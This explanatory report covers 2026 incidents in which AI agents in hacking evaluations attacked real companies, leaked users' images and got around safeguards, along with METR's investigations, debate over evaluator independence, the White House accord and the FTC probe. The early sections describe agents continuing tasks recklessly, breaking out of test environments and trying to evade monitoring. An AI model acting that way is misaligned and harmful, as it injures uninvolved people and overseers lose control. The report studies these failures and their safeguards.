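By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the exercise, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

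Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The 30% figure is weaker evidence of what the newer models would do to a real company, because they acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

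Anthropic reached this view before METR had published anything on the incidents, so METR cannot take credit for it. But while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation in August, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. The set included the January incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

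### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. In July, Anthropic had said it was discussing letting METR run the models involved.

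These terms are broader than OpenAI's and could let METR look for a wider pattern, which its work at OpenAI did not cover. It is too early to know whether METR will disagree with Anthropic's account or how much it will be able to publish. METR's October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project.

If METR started soon after the agreement, it was in the middle of the Anthropic investigation when the FTC official named it on 30 September. The timing is relevant to the FTC because METR may already have held evidence about the incidents that neither it nor Anthropic had made public.

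### How tests can cause harm

A test of hacking ability can harm people who have nothing to do with it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why these tests are particularly risky. Testers often switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public version of a model, to measure what the model can do without them. The exercises reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to turn up. An agent given an impossible exercise is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

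An agent that looks outside a sealed test environment finds nothing, but it may find a real company if someone has mistakenly connected the environment to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only protection. Its instructions to the model made matters worse, because a model that has been told it has no internet access has a reason to treat every website as part of the test.

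The British case shows that a test can also go wrong when the testers give the agent internet access on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one of METR's donors, tests models before release. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to see how people might misuse them. AISI ran the test that went wrong from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

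AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, according to its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The actions targeted real people and organisations, but they failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Most came from an agent using Mythos 5, and a couple from one using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

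On 31 August Anthropic said it was analysing the British incident alongside its own and planned to work with METR on an independent review. The agreement it described nine days later covers only the four incidents in tests that used Irregular's environments, so METR is not known to have investigated the British incident.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. Partners that run such tests with reduced safeguards should:

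- keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation;
- make sure that the exercise has a solution;
- give the model explicit limits, such as an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that it has no access;
- monitor the model as it works, and stop any run that goes outside those limits.

Some tests may still need internet access. When those tests involve unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond the test's limits.

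The British and Irregular cases show that an outside evaluator that can provide evidence about a lab may also have helped cause the harm. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when their tests lead to hacks. None of the incidents described here happened in a test run by METR, and METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no attacks on outsiders.

### Further disclosures in September

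On 25 September, five days before the FTC confirmed its investigation, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data included 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. The agents had posted the images as unlisted links, and some were still online when the news site Axios reported the leak. Brinsa gives no date for the leak itself.

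The leak affected fewer systems than the attack on Hugging Face, but it is closer to the FTC's usual work. The images came from users of a consumer product, who may have expected OpenAI to keep the images private even if they had allowed it to train on them.

On 26 September Axios reported that the two labs and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got around safeguards, broken out of test environments, hijacked websites or tried to evade monitoring. The number is less alarming than it sounds because, as Brinsa points out, many of the attempts failed, most are not known to have harmed anyone, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The coverage does not name METR as one of the outside researchers.

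## The September 2026 debate over who should check AI companies

By mid-September, the summer's incidents had started an argument over who should check the labs, with METR at its centre. On 18 September, 12 days before the FTC official named METR, Curi reported a race to decide who would evaluate the labs' models and controls. Few people expected Washington to act quickly, and the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself.

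A White House official told Curi that the leading companies first had to agree on what they wanted. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies that considered the situation dire were free to hold back their own models. The administration had a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

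### The candidates

METR was an obvious candidate to check AI companies because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed it. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "such as METR" the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

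Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the top companies. One alternative was to use contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

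On the day Curi's article appeared, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would also evaluate its models from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

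None of these candidates would clearly be more independent than METR. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Rival labs would have a reason to exaggerate each other's faults.

### The case against METR and the replies

Three attacks on METR appeared in three days. The crudest, the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), called METR's people "woke elitists" and traced the group to leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. The insults have no bearing on METR's tests, but ARC, where METR began, did receive money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker associated with effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving.

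Gyges (2026) made the most careful case, answering "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges praised METR's professionalism and candour but argued that it was too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving financed. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. Bass (2026) went further in a post on X, arguing that METR could not afford to see Anthropic fail and was effectively on its payroll. Bass said that a foundation set up by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, held more than $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, up from $500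 million about 16 months earlier.

METR replies that it takes no funding from labs. If that is true, Bass's payroll claim is wrong. The indirect link that Gyges describes is more plausible, but a donor's Anthropic stock is weak evidence that METR would soften a finding about an Anthropic model, and no one is known to have shown that a donor influenced METR's work. The critics have a better argument in the free tokens, which come directly from the companies METR evaluates. Gyges values the tokens in the millions of dollars, though METR has not published a total.

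The two sides largely agree on the facts about staff and social circles. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at labs are well suited to evaluating models.

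The spokesperson addressed the board seat but not the general closeness. Whether that closeness disqualifies METR depends on the standard. Gyges applies the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated, and thinks METR would probably have to step aside under those rules. Researchers who review a colleague's paper follow looser rules, and much of METR's work has been closer to that kind of review. But Amodei compared evaluators to bank supervisors, which suggests using the stricter standard.

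METR's dependence on access is harder to defend. Unlike bank supervisors, METR has no legal powers, and Anthropic can ask it to leave. METR has admitted that concern about future invitations affected how it drafted the Hugging Face report. The October arrangement at Anthropic improved matters somewhat. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic still redacted most of the key evidence behind the first assessment, but METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

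Access does not guarantee good work either. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. METR's small size is a disadvantage here. Gyges doubts that its staff of about 35 could even record what Anthropic, with thousands of employees, is doing. The Hugging Face investigation, in which AI assistants did most of the reading, supports this worry.

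Bass also accuses METR of having an interest in alarming findings. Bass argues that METR's funders also pay for journalism about AI danger, and that the resulting fear benefits Anthropic by making its models seem more powerful and METR by increasing demand for evaluators.

METR's published findings do not look like those of an organisation that only wants to alarm people. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, and it lowered its time horizon estimates after finding a mistake. These examples would not persuade Bass, because Bass can explain a reassuring finding as a favour to Anthropic and an alarming one as publicity for it. Since that explanation fits every finding, it cannot be tested against METR's findings.

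A more modest version of the charge is reasonable. People who join METR tend to think that advanced AI could be dangerous, and demand for their work rises when others think so too. The best protection against this bias is to let outsiders check the work. Outsiders have checked the time horizon data, but they cannot check confidential evidence from inside a lab.

Gyges concludes that governments should impose oversight by law. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). But government testers can have problems with independence too. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

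### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop advanced models, did not sign.

The signatories promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The promises are voluntary, but the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

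The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended as one of its vice chairs. The White House then published these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
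| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum internal standards to these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use. The standards are also internal, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by setting undemanding ones. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

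The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complained in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but without these definitions two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's policy on money from AI labs helps it meet the financial criterion. The operational criterion is harder to meet for METR, or for any evaluator that can see unreleased models only when a lab agrees.

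### How an audit differs from METR's research

An audit checks what a company does against an existing standard. Suppose a standard requires a lab to keep every hacking test off the internet unless a manager has approved an exception. An auditor might choose 60 tests at random, check the network settings and approvals for each, and report that three broke the rule. The lab would know what to fix, and a second auditor should get a similar result. But a lab could pass this audit and still have a dangerous model, because the rule covers only how the lab runs its tests.

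METR's research usually starts with an open question, such as how long a task an agent can complete or why a group of agents attacked a company. There is often no pass mark, and METR may have to invent the method. This approach suits new dangers that no rule covers yet, but it is less useful for showing that a company did what it promised.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR studied how the agents reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI's terms left the quality of its safeguards out of the study. An auditor would have started with those safeguards and might never have read the agents' reasoning.

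METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits, because they compare evidence with a threshold that Anthropic set in advance. But even after seeing extensive internal data, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models might have crossed the threshold. A rule about network settings leaves much less room for such disagreement than a threshold for automated research.

Desai argues that oversight needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and professional auditors, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She also says a firm should face scrutiny if it audits controls it helped design. That could be a problem for METR, which helped shape the labs' safety policies.

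Another problem is that AI changes faster than the methods for evaluating it, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A standard written in January could miss abilities that models acquire by summer. Desai describes one attempt to deal with this, which combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

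### Whether METR has become an auditor

As of 6 December 2026, no company is known to have named METR as the auditor it must hire by the end of the month. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their work with METR to the accord.

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, it cited the accord's promise to work with "auditors or evaluators". Anthropic was also using Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and presented this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's claim plausible and thinks the assessors are good choices, but points out that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

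The White House's December wording is narrower than the accord's because it mentions only an external auditor. METR accepts no payment from labs, so a lab could not hire it in the usual sense unless METR changed its policy. The administration is not known to have said whether an unpaid evaluator would count.

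## What has been said about METR's place in the investigation, and why it may have been named

News of the FTC's investigation broke on 30 September, the day after the White House signing. Almost everything public about METR's place in it comes from a few sentences in that day's reports. No official gave a reason for including METR, so any explanation has to rely on the exact wording of those sentences and on who supplied it.

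### How the first reports described METR

The New York Post published the story first, and other outlets went to the FTC to confirm it. A senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to issue formal demands for information and compel executives to testify. An early version of the Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), described the recipients as "top AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR". That wording is a paraphrase, so either the official or the reporter may have put METR among the developers.

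The early version did not explain what METR does. The fuller version in the Milwaukee Sun added that Anthropic and OpenAI had used METR to investigate security incidents. The article does not attribute this detail to the official. It looks like background a reporter added to explain an unfamiliar name, though a reader could easily take it as the FTC's reason for naming METR.

CBS News used milder terms. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays its report that the FTC planned to request information from "the companies, including the nonprofit research group METR", without mentioning testimony from METR's executives. Capelouto and Gold went furthest, writing in a Semafor headline that the FTC "probes" METR. Their opening sentence says the agency is investigating the labs and a safety watchdog over the dangers of "their technology", which makes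 little sense for METR, since it tests other organisations' models. A second Semafor item that evening, Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026), named only OpenAI and Anthropic in its opening.

METR does not appear in the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), the first short version of ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), or Walker's Axios story, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). These omissions do not contradict Reuters. The FTC spokesperson who confirmed the investigation to the Associated Press declined to say anything more, and, according to Constantin, a spokesperson refused to name any other companies to CNBC.

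The FTC was more guarded in its official statements than in its anonymous briefings. Its spokespeople confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The clearest source for METR being named is the unnamed official who spoke to Reuters.

Within two days, a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made a stronger claim about METR. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that reports had confirmed a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The column links to Reuters, which had reported only that METR would receive demands, so the column is not separate evidence that METR is a target.

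A senior FTC official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started an investigation into "the leading AI firms", as quoted by Constantin. This quotation may be the best evidence from the first day about METR's place in the investigation. The phrase describes OpenAI and Anthropic much better than METR, which suggests that the labs were the subject of the investigation, although the official may not have had METR in mind when choosing those words.

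### When the investigation began

The reports also disagree about when the FTC started. Some of the disagreement is over what the same New York Post article said.

| Report | Whose account it gives | When the investigation began |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | Senior FTC official, in the New York Post | "A few weeks ago", but before the Hugging Face incident |
| CBS News | The FTC | "This summer" |
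| Associated Press | New York Post | Months ago |
| Walker | Not stated | Weeks ago, but before OpenAI's disclosure |
| Capelouto and Gold | Not stated | Earlier this year, before the OpenAI model went rogue |

The FTC may have opened the investigation in June or early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, all the accounts would be roughly right, except that "a few weeks ago" would be an understatement.

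The FTC may instead have opened the investigation in late August or September, with only Ferguson's interest in the companies going back further. This is consistent with the Reuters report, in which the official said that Ferguson had "concerns" about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face and that the attack made the matter more urgent. An FTC chair can have concerns about a company for months before the agency opens an investigation. If another reporter described those concerns as an investigation, "a few weeks ago" and "this summer" could both be accurate.

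More reports support the earlier date, but that is weak evidence if they all rely on the same official. The FTC's internal paperwork opening the investigation would presumably show which date is correct.

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July. If the FTC's own investigation began before the attack, METR's work on the incident cannot have been among the original reasons for it. The FTC could have added METR to its list later, however, because it was still drafting the demands on 30 September.

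### The demands of October and what followed

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed them the next day and again declined to comment further.

In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) mentioned later demands to "third party AI organizations". This phrase distinguishes these organisations from the labs, while the Reuters wording two weeks earlier did not. The phrase would fit METR, but also Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Irregular.

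OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) writes in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the reports contained no statement from Anthropic.

On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, according to an FTC spokesperson cited in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its stock market debut to investors the same day. The company has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

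The 26 October article is also the latest detailed account of who had received demands, and it does not name METR. It says OpenAI was the only other AI company the FTC had subpoenaed earlier that month, and that more organisations would receive demands later. So METR had probably not received a demand for documents by then.

However, the spokesperson also told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had received demands to testify, without naming the people or the companies. These individuals could have included someone at METR, since the September reports had called it an AI company, though it is not one in the usual sense. Nothing in the article points to METR in particular.

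METR did not immediately respond to Reuters in September. The coverage up to 26 October contains no comment from METR about the investigation, no comment from OpenAI or Anthropic about METR's inclusion, and no explanation from the FTC. METR may have received a demand since then.

Most recipients of a demand may never face a case, so METR might not either, even if it receives one. For example, the FTC investigated "brand safety", the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that might embarrass the advertiser. It sent demands to 17 firms and then sued three advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, according to *Explaining civil investigative demand* (Rijo, 2026). One investigation is not enough to estimate METR's chances, but it shows that the FTC can seek evidence from many more firms than it sues.

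By December the FTC was also under pressure from Congress. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats signalled plans to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. The Republican complaint gives the FTC a reason to continue its investigation, since it is one of the agencies that could enforce those laws against AI companies.

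### What Ferguson has said about AI

Ferguson had a record of restraint towards AI companies before the investigation. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued that an unfairness case needs proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. He thought that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because its users might deceive people went beyond the agency's authority. After becoming chair, he had the FTC cancel its order against Rytr.

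After the summer's incidents, Ferguson became much more willing to hold AI companies responsible. On 25 September, at an event organised by Reuters, he objected to talking about agents as if they were people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid blame. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summed up his position as holding the human operators responsible.

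Ferguson also applied this view to testing in an interview that week. According to the Milwaukee Sun, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for any harm if the tests lead to hacks. He wanted the government to try existing laws before passing new ones.

These views are compatible with Ferguson's dissent in Rytr, in which he objected to blaming a company for what its customers might do. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running the agents itself, and the intrusion had already happened.

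Ferguson has also questioned the labs' motives for warning about AI. In mid-September he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they could agree to limit AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In Walker's sharper account, Ferguson accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding regulations, which he said would form a "moat" protecting the leading companies from smaller competitors.

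Ferguson also helps lead President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, as co-chair or, in later coverage, vice chair. In early October the task force told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix the problems. The order responded to what Curi describes, in quotation marks, as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Ferguson therefore helps make policy for the labs while running an agency that can investigate and sue them.

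### The case that METR holds evidence

METR's incident work is the most obvious reason for the FTC to want its files. The files probably include notes from METR's work at OpenAI and its private reports for the labs. On 30 September, METR was probably partway through its investigation at Anthropic.

The October demands fit this explanation, since METR could help investigators check the labs' answers about security incidents. For example, if OpenAI gave the FTC a set of transcripts from July, METR's notes might contain a reference to one missing from the set, or a researcher's account that differed from what OpenAI told the agency.

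METR may also have drafts and correspondence showing what the labs asked it to change or remove before publication. These would be useful in a deception inquiry as part of the audit trails that Ferguson has said "tell the real story".

The main objection is that the labs have most of the same evidence, usually in a more complete form. METR may not have kept copies of the transcripts it saw at OpenAI's offices, and its agreed scope there left out OpenAI's safeguards and response. These are reasons for the FTC to go to the labs first, as it did, but METR's notes and drafts could still be useful.

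It is also odd that the official named METR but not Redwood Research or Irregular, which also knew about the incidents. However, the official introduced the list with "including", so it may not have been complete, and METR is by far the best known of the three.

Despite these objections, this is the most likely explanation. It doesn't require misconduct by METR or a hidden motive at the FTC, and it fits the later plan to approach third-party organisations after the labs.

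If the FTC sends METR a demand, requests for METR's correspondence with the labs, its interview notes and its private reports would strongly support this explanation.

### A loose grouping with developers

METR may also have been described as one of the "top AI developers" because of careless wording. The official may have been working from a list of organisations due to receive demands. If most of them were labs, the official or the reporter could have called them all developers, even though METR was on the list for some other reason.

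There is good evidence that people used such labels loosely that day. CBS News counted a nonprofit among "the companies", and the summary above Constantin's article says the investigation covers "labs including METR". Both descriptions are wrong in the same way and may have come from the same briefing.

A more extreme version is that the official named METR by mistake and the FTC never intended to send it anything. This is hard to believe, because METR is a small organisation that few people outside the field had heard of before 2026. Curi's report that third parties would receive demands also makes a mistake less likely, though her source did not name METR.

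A mistake in the FTC's planning is more plausible. Staff new to the subject might have listed METR because they believed that it builds AI models or that the labs own it. METR's evaluations appear in the labs' system cards, which could add to the confusion. But the press widely reported METR's name and role in September, when the labs promised outside evaluators more access. METR had also published a 91-page report with Redwood on incidents the FTC was investigating. Anyone preparing a demand to METR would probably have learned what it does within minutes.

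Reuters probably called METR a developer because of careless wording, but that does not explain why the FTC was interested in METR. The FTC could still have wanted METR as a witness.

Comparing METR's demand with the labs' would show whether the FTC shared the press's confusion. If METR received the same questions about marketing and privacy policies, the FTC probably treated it as another developer. If the questions were written for an evaluator, the agency understood what METR does, whatever the official told Reuters.

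### METR's own tests and statements

The FTC might be interested in METR's own conduct. Ferguson's comment about cybersecurity tests referred to developers, but his reasoning applies to anyone who instructs an agent. If a person who tells a tool to break into a computer is responsible for the result, it should not matter whether that person works for a lab or an evaluator. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July showed that an outside evaluator's agents can act against real people and organisations.

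Lawyers disagree about how far existing law applies in such cases. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked lawyers, former officials and members of Congress which laws might apply. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but no human at a lab had told the agents to attack outsiders. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to that law as it stands.

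Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argued that this defence gets weaker with each incident. Only the first company whose agents attacked an outsider could say it did not know they might do so. This reasoning would also apply to an evaluator that ran a hacking test without adequate precautions after July 2026.

Some of the people Johnson interviewed thought the FTC could treat these hacks as unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC would then not have to prove criminal intent. This approach could in principle cover a METR test, although METR's nonprofit status raises separate legal questions.

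However, there is no known hack that METR could be held responsible for, and METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found none. Under Ferguson's reasoning in the Rytr case, the FTC could call a practice unfair only if it caused substantial injury, so a test that harmed nobody would not meet that standard.

METR's public statements are another possible subject. Labs print METR's conclusions in their system cards, sometimes after editing them, and this may make customers trust a model more. If a lab used a METR finding to mislead customers, the FTC would want to know what METR had told the lab and what the lab had changed. But the FTC would then be investigating the lab's conduct, with METR as a witness.

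METR would be a target only if investigators suspected that it had itself misled people. Because labs give METR free tokens, critics have attacked its claim to be independent. But METR discloses the tokens on the same website where it says it takes no funding from AI companies, which would make a deception case hard to build. No official has publicly connected the investigation to these criticisms.

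This explanation is possible but has little support. Capelouto and Gold and Zweifel-Keegan describe METR as a subject of the investigation, but their descriptions add almost nothing because neither source identifies anything that METR did wrong.

METR promised a fuller account of its own evaluations in August, which would help because it should show whether any of METR's agents reached outside systems. A demand for METR's test logs, network settings and internal messages about safeguards would be stronger evidence that the FTC was examining METR itself.

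### Political pressure

The suspicion that politics played a part rests mainly on timing. METR had come under political attack after Amodei proposed it as an evaluator in September, and Ferguson publicly questioned the labs' motives for seeking regulation that same month. Then, before the FTC had sent any demands, one of its officials told reporters that METR would receive one.

The last step, naming METR in public, is the most suggestive, because the FTC did not need to do so to get METR's files. An agency can damage an organisation's reputation just by linking it to an investigation, and a small nonprofit that depends on donors and on access to labs has more to lose from this than OpenAI does.

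Nobody appears to have publicly alleged that the FTC named METR for political reasons. The one related complaint came from Anthropic, which warned in its stock market prospectus that it was likely to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on the company in October appeared to confirm this. But Anthropic's warning was about itself, and the FTC also sent demands to OpenAI and to individuals at other companies.

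Ferguson's known complaints also fit METR poorly. He accuses AI companies of wanting a "moat" that protects them from competitors, and METR has no product to protect. Someone who shared his suspicion might still see METR as part of the labs' plan, because mandatory evaluations could be expensive for smaller developers. Ferguson doesn't make that argument about METR in any of the coverage.

Later events also make it somewhat less likely that there was a campaign to discredit METR. The official named METR in a single list, and the FTC did not mention METR when confirming the October demands. Anthropic and OpenAI have since linked their work with METR to the White House accord, and there is no public sign that the White House objected.

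Even an FTC chair with no interest in METR's politics would have had good reason to open the investigation and to ask METR what it knew. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, the public was alarmed, and members of both parties wanted the government to respond. According to Constantin, House Democrats had been pressing both labs for answers since August.

A political motive could exist alongside a legitimate one, so a demand limited to the incidents would not rule it out. The relevant evidence would be messages among Ferguson's office, the White House and the FTC staff about whom to include and what to tell the press. Those messages could become public through a records request, a lawsuit or a congressional inquiry.

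## What the FTC can demand from a nonprofit evaluator

The FTC can demand evidence from almost any organisation, including ones it cannot sue. Because METR is a charity, an FTC lawsuit against it would face serious legal obstacles, but these would do little to stop the FTC from demanding its files.

### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act sets a three-part test for an unfair practice, which appears in the U.S. Code (2022), the official collection of federal statutes:

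- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

For example, ChatGPT users could not have avoided OpenAI's leak of their images, because they had no way of knowing what the agents were doing. The leak also had no obvious benefits. The FTC would have more trouble showing that the injury was substantial, unless the images were intimate or identified people.

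If a lab or an evaluator carelessly connects a dangerous agent to the internet during a hacking test, the practice might be unfair even if the agent does no damage, because the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury. Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case suggests that he would want evidence of real injury, but the statute does not strictly require it.

The test for deception comes from the FTC's 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose a lab advertises that "independent experts found our model safe" when an evaluator tested only whether the model could automate AI research. The advertisement could be deceptive even if the lab's marketing staff believed it.

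### Why the FTC can question organisations it cannot sue

The FTC Act lets the agency act against corporations, but it defines a corporation as an entity "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members", which excludes an ordinary charity.

The leading case on the FTC's power over nonprofits is *California Dental Association v. Federal Trade Commission*. The association was a nonprofit that helped its members, about three-quarters of the state's dentists, get insurance and cheaper loans, lobbied for them and promoted their services. Justice Souter (1999) wrote for the US Supreme Court that the FTC could act against a nonprofit that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. The court did not decide whether the FTC could also act against a nonprofit that has no such members but does a lot of business or competes with for-profit firms.

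METR does not exist to increase the profits of any members. Labs may benefit when METR's findings reassure customers, but they are not members of METR. METR's position is slightly weaker on the question the Supreme Court left open, because it does some of the same work that Accenture does for profit and has a paid contract with the European AI Office. But donations fund nearly all of METR's work, so it has a good argument that the FTC cannot sue it.

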